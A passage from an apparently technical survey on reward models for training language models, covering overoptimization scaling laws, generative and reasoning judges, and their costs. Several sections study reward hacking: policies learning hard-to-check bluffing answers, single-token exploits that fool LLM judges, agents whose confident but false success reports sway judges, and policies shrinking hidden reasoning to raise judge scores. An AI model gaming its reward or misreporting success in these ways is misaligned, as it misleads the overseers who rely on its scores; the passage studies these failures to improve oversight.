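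The predictor is also cheap. Its complexity depends on the tests and on $\varepsilon$, and not at all on how hard the verdict is to compute. One of the two proofs builds $h$ step by step, with all values rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Start with $h=0$. If some test reveals a discrepancy, so that $\mathbb{E}[(g-h)f]>\varepsilon$, replace $h$ with $h+\varepsilon f$, or use $-f$ if the discrepancy has the opposite sign. The mean squared error then falls by

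$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g-h)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(g-h-\varepsilon f)^2\big]=2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[(g-h)f\big]-\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f^2\big]\ge\varepsilon^2$$

The error is at most 1 at the start and cannot fall below 0, so the procedure ends after at most $1/\varepsilon^2$ corrections, or 400 for $\varepsilon=0.05$. The running sum can leave the permitted range, so Trevisan and colleagues cut it off at −1 and 1 and show that the limit on the number of corrections still holds.

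Training a reward model on verdicts resembles this procedure, since each update corrects the model's scores for a pattern it had been scoring too high or too low. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable predictor exists, and ordinary training may not find it. In experiments by Stanton and colleagues, student networks failed to match their teachers even though they could in principle have copied them exactly.

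The predictor $h$ may disagree with the overseer on many individual answers, and it must if the verdict is hard to compute on average. The theorem guarantees, however, that no test in $F$ can systematically separate the answers that $h$ overrates from those that it underrates. It also implies that the average error of $h$ is at most about twice that of any function in $F$, so $h$ is close to the best predictor at this level of complexity. Trevisan and colleagues derive the hard-core lemma from the same theorem by weighting each answer in proportion to the gap between $g$ and $h$.

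### An observer with more computation

The reward model therefore matches the overseer only relative to a set of tests. Trevisan and colleagues prove that a somewhat larger test can detect the difference. For every size $s$, there is a verdict function that no circuit with up to $s$ gates can imitate well. A circuit larger by only a polynomial factor in the input length can compute the verdict itself, so it can tell the real verdicts almost perfectly from the imitations those smaller circuits produce.

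A policy can use more computation than its reward model. The largest InstructGPT policy was far bigger than its reward model, and current policies can reason at length and run tools before answering. A policy may therefore be able to work out which of two answers is sound when the reward model gives both the same score.

Dwork and colleagues extended the idea to observers who can examine the predictor. To apply their definition to a reward model, show an observer a question, an answer and a verdict. The verdict comes either from the overseer or from a coin weighted by the reward model's score, so that a score of 0.6 gives "approve" 60% of the time. The reward model is outcome indistinguishable to a set of observers $\mathcal{A}$ if, for every observer $A$ in the set,

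$$\big|\Pr[A(z,\text{overseer's verdict})=1]-\Pr[A(z,\text{coin's verdict})=1]\big|\le\varepsilon$$

Their example observer is a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. At the lowest of four levels of access, the board sees only patient files and outcomes. At the second, it also sees the program's prediction for each patient. At the third, it can ask for predictions about patients of its own choosing, and at the highest, it can read the program's code. According to *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2023), the lowest level corresponds to the 2009 notion, and the second corresponds to calibration within every group of cases that the observers can pick out. This is stricter than requiring a reward model to be calibrated overall.

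At the lower two levels, a predictor of size about $s/\varepsilon^2$ is enough for observers of size $s$. For observers that may make $q$ queries, the known construction needs a predictor of size $s\cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$, which is enormous for small $\varepsilon$. Dwork and colleagues also show, under plausible assumptions from complexity theory, that no construction can keep the size polynomial in both $s$ and $1/\varepsilon$ at the upper two levels. Reinforcement learning resembles the level with queries because the policy submits its own answers and receives their scores, 128,000 times in the modest run described earlier. The comparison is loose because the policy does not receive the overseer's verdicts, though a policy that can work out which answers are sound already has much of the same information.

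However, a stronger observer does not always find a difference. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) proves that for each verdict function, there is some size $s$ at which a predictor withstands tests of size $s^{100}$. This is consistent with the earlier result because Trevisan and colleagues fix the predictor's size before choosing a verdict function that defeats it, whereas here the verdict function comes first. The theorem gives little practical reassurance, because with a tolerance of 0.1 the size it guarantees can be as large as $n^{10^{300}}$ for inputs of $n$ bits.

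All these guarantees are also averages over a fixed distribution of answers, and a policy in training changes that distribution.

### Why training can favour answers that are hard to check

Suppose a reward model sorts answers into three kinds, scoring clearly correct answers 0.95, clearly wrong ones 0.05 and hard-to-check ones 0.6. Suppose also that the overseer approves 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, however hard they are to check. The score of 0.6 is then calibrated if about 61% of the hard-to-check answers in the training sample were correct, since $0.05+0.9\times0.61\approx0.6$.

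Now consider a policy that solves a particular problem with probability $p$. If it answers clearly, its expected reward is

$$0.95\,p+0.05\,(1-p)=0.05+0.9\,p$$

An answer that is hard to check gets a reward of 0.6 whether or not it is correct. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, it gains from writing such an answer whenever $0.05+0.9p<0.6$, which means $p<0.61$. This threshold is the share of correct answers in the training sample's hard-to-check group, because the reward model rewards every hard-to-check answer as if it had that chance of being correct.

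| Answer | Chance of being correct | Expected reward | Overseer's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, easy problem | 90% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Clear, difficult problem | 30% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Hard to check, difficult problem | 30% | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Hard to check, little attempt at solving | 10% | 0.60 | 0.14 |

Reinforcement learning would therefore push the policy towards hard-to-check answers on difficult problems. It would also remove the incentive to solve those problems. If the policy improved its success rate from 30% to 50%, a clear answer would still earn only 0.5. Hard-to-check answers get the same reward whether the attempt is serious or careless, so nothing in training prevents the success rate from falling to the value in the last row of the table. This can happen without any intention to deceive, as long as the policy sometimes writes both kinds of answer, so that the training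 algorithm can reinforce the one that scores higher.

A developer could collect new verdicts and retrain the reward model. Suppose that the policy's chance of success, $p$, varies evenly from 0 to 1 across problems and does not depend on how it writes. After the first round of training, the policy writes hard-to-check answers to every problem with $p$ below 0.61. On average 31% of these answers are correct, so the retrained reward model scores them at about 0.33. The threshold then falls from 0.61 to 0.31, and the policy goes back to writing clear answers to problems with $p$ above 0.31. The next two rounds lower the score to 0.19 and then 0.12, and the threshold to 0.15 and then 0.08.

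Retraining thus removes most of the incentive to bluff in this example, but it also penalises some correct answers that have no easily checked form. A true statement that a network has no Hamiltonian cycle would now score 0.12, the same as the bluffs, and the policy would learn to avoid it. Debate is one proposed defence, because it can separate the true claims from the bluffs.

The example assumes that the policy can easily make any answer hard to check and that the reward model treats all such answers alike. Real reward models have many kinds of partial evidence, so the effect may be weaker, and measuring it requires experiments.

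### The overoptimization experiments of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the standard measurements of what happens when a policy trains on an imperfect copy of its overseer. Collecting enough human verdicts would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project as the overseer and called it the gold model. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions, always preferring the answer it scored higher. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They left out two even smaller proxies that did hardly better than chance.

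The researchers then optimised against each proxy, either by best-of-$n$ sampling or by reinforcement learning, and measured how the gold score changed. They tracked how far the policy had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the optimised policy's distribution of answers differs from the initial one. For best-of-$n$ sampling it equals $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, about 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and the initial policy's gold score set to zero, two formulas fitted the results:

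$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the gain as optimisation begins, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Their values differ between the two methods. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ with a gold score of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and returns to its starting level at $d=\alpha/\beta$. Halving $\beta$ while holding $\alpha$ fixed doubles the peak's height and its distance from the start. The number of samples needed to reach the peak grows much more, since a peak at $d=1.5$ corresponds to 25 samples and a peak at $d=3$ to about 22,000. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

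Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then tested its predictions up to $n=60{,}000$. The proxy score kept rising after the gold score began to fall, so a developer who watched only the training reward would not have noticed the problem.

With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters, larger proxy reward models gave higher, later peaks. Both best-of-$n$ coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy, so the whole benefit of size came from a smaller $\beta$. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

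Training proxies on more comparisons also raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed close to chance. Four passes through the same comparisons helped no more than one, but four times as many comparisons helped a lot. There was weak evidence that proxies with equal loss on the test comparisons held up equally well under optimisation, whether they reached that loss through size or data.

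Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not overoptimize sooner. It started with a higher score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is evidence against a simple link in which stronger policies overoptimize sooner because they find more of a reward model's errors, but it comes from only two policy sizes. Gao and colleagues also considered their models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately and warned that the trends might break down for models that can.

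Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same change in score, so KL is a poor way to compare the two. At equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning initially showed a wider gap between proxy and gold scores but reached a higher peak gold score. Penalizing movement away from the initial policy had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues suspected that this result was sensitive to their training settings.

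The formula also gives an estimate of how much retraining the proxy helps. If a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new proxy for each, and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold score is $\beta d\ln k$ higher than with a single proxy. Each doubling of the number of stages adds about $0.69\,\beta d$. Gao and colleagues derived this estimate without testing it, and expected it to fail beyond some number of stages.

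The gold model was a weak stand-in for an overseer that deliberates. It scored the same text as the proxies, also in a single pass, so its only advantage was size. The experiment measures how much is lost when a smaller model is trained on limited data to copy a larger one. It does not cover verdicts that rest on search, debate or outside information, for which $\beta$ could be larger. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

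### How much optimisation a set of verdicts can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The overseer compares $M$ pairs, a share $p$ of all possible answers suits any given question, and the policy may move by a KL divergence of at most $K$. The average gain in quality then satisfies

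$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit has two sources. First, a policy that stays close to its starting point cannot concentrate on good answers, which caps the gain at $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Second, the $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit a given question. Even with perfect knowledge of those, the policy could only pick the best of them, and the expected quality of the best of many normal draws grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Aouad and colleagues also construct cases that come within a constant factor of the limit.

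They advise letting $K$ grow in step with $\ln(pM)$. A smaller $K$ wastes some of the verdicts, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Extra verdicts bring small returns, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its comparisons. For each of 128 new questions, they took the answer the proxy scored highest among up to 8,192 and recorded the peak gold score. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak across ten dataset sizes, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the test could not distinguish it from $\sqrt{\ln M}$ at that proxy size, but $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fit better for the larger proxies. When random noise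 changed 33.6% of the labels, the pattern held, with a slightly looser fit.

These results support the view that peak performance grows very slowly with the number of verdicts. They are weaker evidence about an overseer more capable than the reward model that copies it, because the gold standard was again a reward model, and the experiments selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy. The theory also assumes that the quality of each answer is unrelated to that of any other. Real reward models generalise from patterns that answers share, so the formula is not a strict upper limit on their performance. The formula also does not represent verdicts that the reward model cannot compute.

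### When imperfect scores only slow the gain

There is a case for thinking that overoptimization is a lesser problem. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, state it for best-of-$N$ sampling. Let $G$ be the overseer's rating of an answer and $P$ the reward model's score, both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If they are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, then

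$$G=\rho P+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$$

where $Z$ is normal with mean 0 and independent of $P$. Choosing the answer with the highest $P$ does not favour any value of $Z$, so $Z$ contributes nothing on average. The expected rating of the chosen answer is

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{chosen}}]=\rho\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max(P_1,\dots,P_N)\big]$$

which is $\rho$ times the gain from a perfect reward model. With a correlation of 0.5, a developer gets half the benefit at every $N$, and more selection always helps. The price is computation. Picking the best of 8 answers with a perfect reward model gives a gain of 1.42 standard deviations, and a reward model with a correlation of 0.5 needs about 270 answers to match it. For very large $N$, matching a perfect reward model takes about $N^{1/\rho^2}$ answers, but at small $N$ this formula greatly overstates the number.

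The result also holds without normal distributions if the reward model is calibrated on each question separately. Best-of-$N$ sampling chooses using only the scores, so an answer it picks with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of approval. The expected verdict on the chosen answer therefore equals its expected score, which cannot fall as $N$ grows. The hard-to-check answers in the earlier example break this condition, because a score of 0.6 was right on average over all questions but too high for the questions that the policy usually gets wrong.

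Gao and colleagues modelled the same situation by treating the proxy score as the gold score plus an independent error. If the gold score is normally distributed and the error is either normal or narrowly bounded, a higher proxy score always implies a higher expected gold score. In their experiments the gold scores fell, so either the errors had some other distribution or the proxies failed in a different way. They thought the main cause was that answers were outside the training distribution.

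Heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution, are enough to cause a fall in quality. Suppose a reward model scores answers perfectly, except that one in 1,000, regardless of quality, gets a large undeserved bonus. The bonuses vary so much in size that when several answers have one, the largest bonus decides which wins. The table gives the expected quality of the chosen answer in standard deviations above the average.

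| Answers to choose from | Perfect scores | Normal errors, correlation 0.5 | Rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 0.00 |

The reward model with rare large errors ranks 99.9% of random pairs correctly, while the one with normal errors ranks only 67% correctly. The first model is also much better at choosing from up to 100 answers. Among 10,000 answers, however, at least one nearly always has a bonus, and the answer the first model chooses is no better than a random one. Average ranking accuracy on a fixed test set barely reflects this problem, because it comes from the very few highest-scoring answers. Testing whether heavy selection is safe therefore requires the overseer to judge the top-scoring answers.

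### Testing the correlation model

Reddy M and Karmakar tested their formula on problems where running a program gives the true result. In the simplest problem, a four-step program had to reproduce eight examples, and a small linear model scored programs by counting which operations they contained. As the number of candidates grew, the programs it picked got better up to about 512 candidates and then much worse. At 2,048 candidates, they matched 10% of the examples, while programs picked by running the candidates matched 83%.

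In a richer language with about 10 billion possible programs, the performance of a weak scoring model with a correlation of about 0.5 levelled off without clearly declining. A stronger model, with a correlation of about 0.77, was still improving at 4,096 candidates. The formula was still too optimistic, since it predicts that the weak model's picks at 4,096 candidates would achieve about 50% of what execution achieved, and they achieved 32%. A reward model with structured errors can therefore do worse than the formula predicts even if its performance never peaks and then declines.

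The result was milder when language models judged code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote solutions to MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them without running them. As the number of candidates rose from 2 to 32, the test results of Haiku's picks fell from 84% to 73% of the best candidate's. Sonnet's fell from 86% to 82%, which could be chance. The problems were easy, with an average solution passing about 81% of its tests, so even poor choices did not lower the results much.

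The linear correlation between Haiku's scores and the test results was only about 0.12, but Haiku's picks were much better than that correlation would predict. Best-of-$N$ sampling depends only on the order of the scores, and the coarseness of Haiku's scores lowered the linear correlation more than it disturbed the order. When Reddy M and Karmakar used rank correlation instead, their median prediction error fell to about 4%, although on just 21 problems. Developers using the correlation model should therefore measure agreement in rank, but even then the model works poorly where errors follow a pattern that a policy can learn.

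In the same experiment, the most overrated of 32 solutions that Haiku wrote in good faith received a judge score that was on average 0.53 higher than its test results justified, on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking a model to write subtly wrong code did not lead to comparable overrating, because most of the code it wrote was right. Training that favours high scores can therefore select overrated answers even when the model isn't trying to deceive the judge.

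Reddy M and Karmakar also trained a policy by reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model. The training reward climbed while the reward measured by executing the answers fell by 90%. When they instead refit the reward model during training on a 10% stream of executed results, the reward measured by execution was six times as high as with the fixed model. Refitting on executed results also worked better than updating the reward model with the same number of verdicts from a language model, so the source of the new labels mattered as well as their timing.

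The choice of which answers to label can also matter. In the small programming language, 150 labels on the scoring model's own top picks improved it more than 1,500 labels on random programs. This advantage disappeared on real Python code. Reddy M and Karmakar suggest that the scoring model was too weak there for its top picks to carry much information.

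## Reward models that reason before they score

A generative reward model writes out a check of each answer before scoring it, so it can distinguish some hard-to-check answers that a scalar model scores alike. How much closer this brings its verdicts to a stronger overseer's depends on what the scalar model was missing.

### Training and querying a generative reward model

The usual method starts with answers whose correct verdicts the developer already knows. A larger language model writes a verification of each answer, several paragraphs of checking that end in "Yes" or "No". The developer discards every verification with the wrong verdict and trains the reward model to write the rest, token by token. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, used QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, to write the verifications, and kept about 172,000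 for their broadest experiment. The filter checks only the verdict, so a verification that reaches the right verdict through faulty reasoning stays in the training data.

To score a new answer $y$ to a question $x$, the reward model writes $M$ separate verifications $w_1,\dots,w_M$. At the point where each verdict belongs, the developer reads off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and averages:

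$$r(x,y)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{p(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,w_i)}{p(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,w_i)+p(\text{No}\mid x,y,w_i)}$$

If four verifications give "Yes" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.10, the score is their average, 0.70. Averaging also reduces the effect of randomness in any one verification.

Reinforcement learning can train the reward model without worked examples of good checking. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, trained a judge this way for English and Indian languages. It reasons about two answers, rates the helpfulness of each and names the better one. It earned 4 points for the right choice and lost points for ratings far from the labels. It lost 8 points if its output had no readable verdict and at most 6 if it had one, so giving a verdict always scored better than giving none. On RM-Bench, the judge scored 90.8, against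 87.3 for a judge with about nine times as many parameters (235 billion). Most of the lead came from pairs in which the style favoured the worse answer.

In a hybrid design, one model writes the reasoning, and a scalar model reads it and gives the score. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) trains both models together to maximize the probability of the overseer's verdict, so the first model needs no separate reward for good reasoning.

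### What written reasoning can and cannot supply

Written reasoning gives the reward model serial steps, and in theory a transformer can solve any problem in P if it writes enough. In the warehouse example, a reward model could work through the 200 orders in 2,000 tokens if it used ten on each.

Reasoning before scoring also allows some search. At 100 tokens per candidate, a 2,000-token verification can examine 20 candidates, while thirty yes-or-no choices produce a billion. The search helps when a good guess comes early, for example when the reward model finds a counterexample to a general claim. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, so the claim that a large network has no Hamiltonian cycle usually remains hard to judge.

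Reasoning cannot supply outside information, so a reward model that cannot see customers' accounts matches at most 80% of the verdicts in the refund example, however long it reasons. Reasoning also cannot recover a fact that the reward model never learned, although it can help combine two facts that it did learn. This fits the earlier JudgeBench results, in which o3-mini scored higher than a scalar model on reasoning questions but lower on knowledge questions.

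### Comparisons with scalar reward models

The largest reported gap between scalar reward models and those that reason first comes from *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot trained one reward model of each kind for mathematics, each on about 800,000 examples. Both received the question, the correct final answer and the policy's answer, and had to decide whether the policy's answer was correct. In manual spot checks, the scalar model was right about 84.4% of the time and the model that reasoned first about 98.5%. Written steps help when the same answer appears in two forms, such as $1/\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2/2$, and matching them takes some algebra. The task was easier than most judging because the reward models were given the correct answer.

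Lee and colleagues tested reward models that could not see the correct answer. They trained four kinds from the same base models. One scalar and one generative model judged each solution as a whole. The other two, also one scalar and one generative, judged it step by step, so one bad step could fail the whole solution. Each reward model then picked the best of several solutions to the same question.

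On mathematics, the generative models beat the scalar ones, and judging step by step helped the scalar models. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, the generative model that judged whole solutions did best overall and did not fall notably behind in any field. Judging step by step no longer helped the scalar models, and the generative model that judged step by step did worst.

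The researchers trace this partly to the length of the solutions. If a reward model recognises a sound step 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will pass a flawless 10-step solution 82% of the time but a flawless 50-step solution only 36% of the time. Lee and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that the error of step-by-step models grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while the error of models that judge the whole solution stays within a fixed limit. Step-by-step models also reject solutions that recover from a mistake. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of cases contained a wrong step but reached the correct answer.

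A third cause was the training data. Verifications of long solutions often disagreed with the step labels, so the filter removed them, and the generative step-by-step model trained mostly on shorter solutions than those in the test. ScalePRM found that a reward model that wrote reasons and marked every step trained the best policy. Its result may differ for this reason, since it covered only mathematics.

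The generative models were also well ahead on medical and legal questions, which seem to require knowledge more than long reasoning. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the scalar models' need for more training data. When they trained on one field at a time, the scalar models got much worse and the generative ones only slightly worse. A generative model still predicts text, as its base model learned to do, so it can use facts from its original training. A scalar model has to learn a new kind of output from the verdicts alone, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that this change of task can distort what the base model had learned. On this account, writing helps a reward model use knowledge it already has.

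The generative models learned from detailed verifications by a 32-billion-parameter model, while the scalar models learned only from labels. Part of the generative models' lead could therefore come from richer training data rather than from reasoning at the time of scoring. Lee and colleagues also did not train a policy on the scores.

### Where longer reasoning stops helping

Sun and colleagues ran four of their judges of computer-using agents at two thinking settings each.

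| Judge | Accuracy at the lower setting | Settings compared | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.1% | no thinking, thinking | 2.83 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.8% | no thinking, thinking | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | very high, maximum | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.5% | very high, maximum | 0.39 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes up for the limits of weaker judges and adds little to the strongest. The table can't fully separate this from diminishing returns on thinking, which would produce the same pattern in judges of equal strength. Both Claude models were already thinking at length in the lower setting, while the Qwen models were not thinking at all. GPT-5.5, one of the most accurate judges in the study, improved from 88.99% at medium effort to 90.36% at very high effort, a larger gain than the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model got from starting to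 think. The smallest gain in the table amounts to about four of the 1,019 runs.

No amount of thinking removed most of the remaining errors. On the hard subset, judges had more trouble with failures that only a careful look at the screen reveals than with planning mistakes, which show up in the agent's written record. When a judge misreads a screenshot, more reasoning does not correct the mistake.

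Results from policy training are more favourable to long reasoning. *RRC* (2026), which turns a generative reward model's rankings into rewards, reports that policies improved as the reward model used more computation to reach its verdicts.

Longer reasoning also creates a practical problem, because developers have to cap its length. Raj and colleagues found that their judge's score on JudgeBench fell from 88.3 to 83.7 when they limited its output to 4,096 tokens, because some outputs ended before the verdict. That put it below the 235-billion-parameter model, which scored 87.4. If every cut-off output counted as an error, and those outputs would otherwise have been as accurate as the rest, the cap stopped about 5% of them. They recommend measuring how often a judge finishes under the cap that the training run will use.

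During policy training, the developer must also decide how to score an answer when the judge gives no verdict. This probably happens most often with long or difficult answers, because the judge can run out of tokens. Scoring those answers zero would punish some correct ones. A middling score would give a fixed reward to answers that are hard to check, which creates the incentive to bluff described in the previous section.

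### What the reasoning costs

The processor time needed depends mostly on how much the reward model writes. The table gives the time to score 128,000 answers, the number in the modest training run described earlier. It is based on a speed of 2,135 tokens per second, which Raj and colleagues measured on one Nvidia H200 processor for a compressed version of their main model. That model has about 32 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. The verification lengths are assumed, and the times exclude reading the answers.

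| Verifications per answer | Tokens per answer | Tokens for 128,000 answers | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short | 500 | 64 million | 8 hours |
| One long | 2,000 | 256 million | 33 hours |
| Ten long | 20,000 | 2.56 billion | 333 hours |

These times are easier to judge against the compute for a whole training run. Raj and colleagues used 763 processor-hours for the reinforcement learning of their released model, which took 40 steps of 2,048 answers each and got its rewards from automatic checks. At that rate, 128,000 answers would take about 1,190 processor-hours. One long verification per answer would add about 3%, and ten would add 28%. The true share is probably higher, because training hardware seldom generates text at full speed and the policy may have to wait for its scores.

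The overhead is much larger relative to a scalar model. Lee and colleagues measured 0.0005 seconds per answer for their scalar models and 0.0571 seconds, 114 times as long, for the generative model that judged whole solutions. At those speeds, scoring 128,000 answers takes about one minute with a scalar model and two hours with the generative one. Most of the difference comes from writing ten verifications for each answer, since a single one would take about 11 times as long as a scalar score.

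Verdicts from the most capable models cost far more than verdicts from a small reward model. Sun and colleagues calculated that judging their 1,019 agent runs would cost $86 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $1.36 with their own 9-billion-parameter reward model, which writes only a short explanation before its verdict. Judging 128,000 runs would cost about $10,800 and $170, respectively.

Comparing answers in pairs can also take a lot of compute, since sixteen answers to one question make 120 pairs. Raj and colleagues arranged the answers in a ring and compared each one only with its neighbours, which takes 16 comparisons. Every answer appears once in first place and once in second, so a preference for either position cancels out.

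*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reduces the computation needed by combining both kinds of reward model in one network. The network can score directly or switch to written reasoning, and after a switch it can reuse what it computed while reading the question and answer.

### Distilling the reasoning away

A developer can also use a reasoning judge as the overseer and train a reward model to predict its scores without writing anything. The strongest 2026 result of this kind is for images. Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Reward*, trained a 27-billion-parameter teacher to judge pictures that a model had generated from written prompts. For each quality, such as realism or how well the picture fits the prompt, the teacher writes its reasoning and then gives a probability $q(s)$ to each possible score $s$. The reward is the expected score:

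$$\mu=\sum_s s\,q(s)$$

If the teacher assigns a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to 4.5, the reward is 4.2. A 9-billion-parameter student then learned to predict these probabilities directly from the prompt and the picture. The probabilities give the student more information than a single score would, since they distinguish a picture that barely earns a 4 from one that almost earns a 4.5.

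The teacher agreed with human preferences 89.6% of the time on a test set that the developers had annotated themselves. The student agreed 88.6% of the time, with a third of the parameters and no written reasoning. Jin and colleagues then used the student to train an image generator, and report a 41.3% net improvement in human preference over the generator they started with.

These two accuracies don't show how closely the student copied its teacher. If they were measured on the same pairs of pictures, the two models could have agreed on anywhere from 78.2% to 99% of them. The result also depends on the task. Everything needed to judge a picture is in the picture and the prompt, and much of the teacher's reasoning consists of applying a fixed scoring guide.

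That guide has up to 20 example pictures for each score on each quality. Jin and colleagues estimate that even 15 would take more than 300,000 tokens, too many to show the reward model each time. But the guide hardly changes from one picture to the next, so training can store its effect in the student's parameters. The arithmetic experiment of Yu and colleagues is more relevant where each verdict needs its own chain of calculation. In that experiment, a student learned almost nothing from the final answers of a teacher that reasoned.

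### Exploits against reasoning judges

One objection to reasoning judges is that a policy can learn to win their approval without solving the problem. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested this with ten responses that contain no solution, such as a lone punctuation mark or a generic phrase that often opens a solution. GPT-4o wrongly approved punctuation-only responses in up to 35% of cases. Specialised reward models made fewer of these errors on the whole, but still made some.

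The researchers then trained new reward models, called Master-RMs, on data that included generic openings labelled as incorrect. These models approved almost none of the ten responses. This is good evidence that training can remove a known exploit, but a policy in training may find others that no one thought to include in the data. The experiment also compared general-purpose models with specialised ones, rather than the same judge with and without written reasoning, so it doesn't show whether reasoning makes a judge easier or harder to fool.

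Reliance on an agent's own account of its work is another weakness. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's written thoughts and actions and left only the screenshots, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Changes to the screenshots altered only 5–7% of verdicts. A judge that depends so heavily on the agent's text is likely to accept a confident but false report of success.

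Sun and colleagues tried to correct this in their own reward models. They collected about 3,100 runs, most of which had failed. The model had wrongly accepted these failed runs but judged them correctly in some repeated attempts. They then trained the model on all the runs by reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format and 0 for a badly formatted one. The model caught more failures but also rejected more successes, and its ability to tell the two apart hardly changed.

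Raj and colleagues trained a policy against their judge. The policy improved by 13.2 points on a coding benchmark and 8.8 on MMLU-Pro, but it got worse at tasks that the judge's preferences did not suit. When asked to copy a short answer from a text, it put the answer in a full sentence, and its scores on these tasks fell by 24 to 38 points. When it translated into English, the share of its output in the right script dropped from 98.6% to 24.5%.

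They recovered 81% of the loss across the six benchmarks that had declined by training the policy to match the word-by-word predictions of its own earlier version. The policy kept all of its gain on MMLU-Pro and about three quarters of its gain in coding, but its score on one instruction-following benchmark fell by 2.6 points.

The judge also saw only the policy's final answers, not its hidden reasoning. When the researchers added a bonus for the shortest reasoning, the average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's scores kept improving. Penalising reasoning that was either longer or shorter than a target still cut its length by 60% and lowered scores on AIME mathematics problems by more than 25 points. The researchers settled on a penalty that applies only above a generous limit.

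## Giving the reward model the overseer's arguments, or sending hard cases back

A reward model that reasons before it scores still has to find the flaw in an answer by itself. Developers can instead give it a proof, another model's objection, or similar material that shows where to look. They can also let it send cases it cannot judge back to the overseer.

### What a certificate adds

Suppose a policy claims that 8,051 is not a prime number. A reward model that reads only the claim has to look for a divisor, and if it tried primes in order, it would rule out 22 before reaching 83. If the policy adds the line "83 × 97 = 8,051", the reward model can check the claim with one multiplication. That line is a certificate, extra material that makes a verdict easy to check.

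Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, define the idea formally. Let $M$ be a checking procedure that takes at most $T$ steps and may consult a person. Claims of some kind have certificates if, for every claim $x$,

$$x\text{ is true}\iff M(x,y)=1\text{ for some }y\text{ of length at most }T$$

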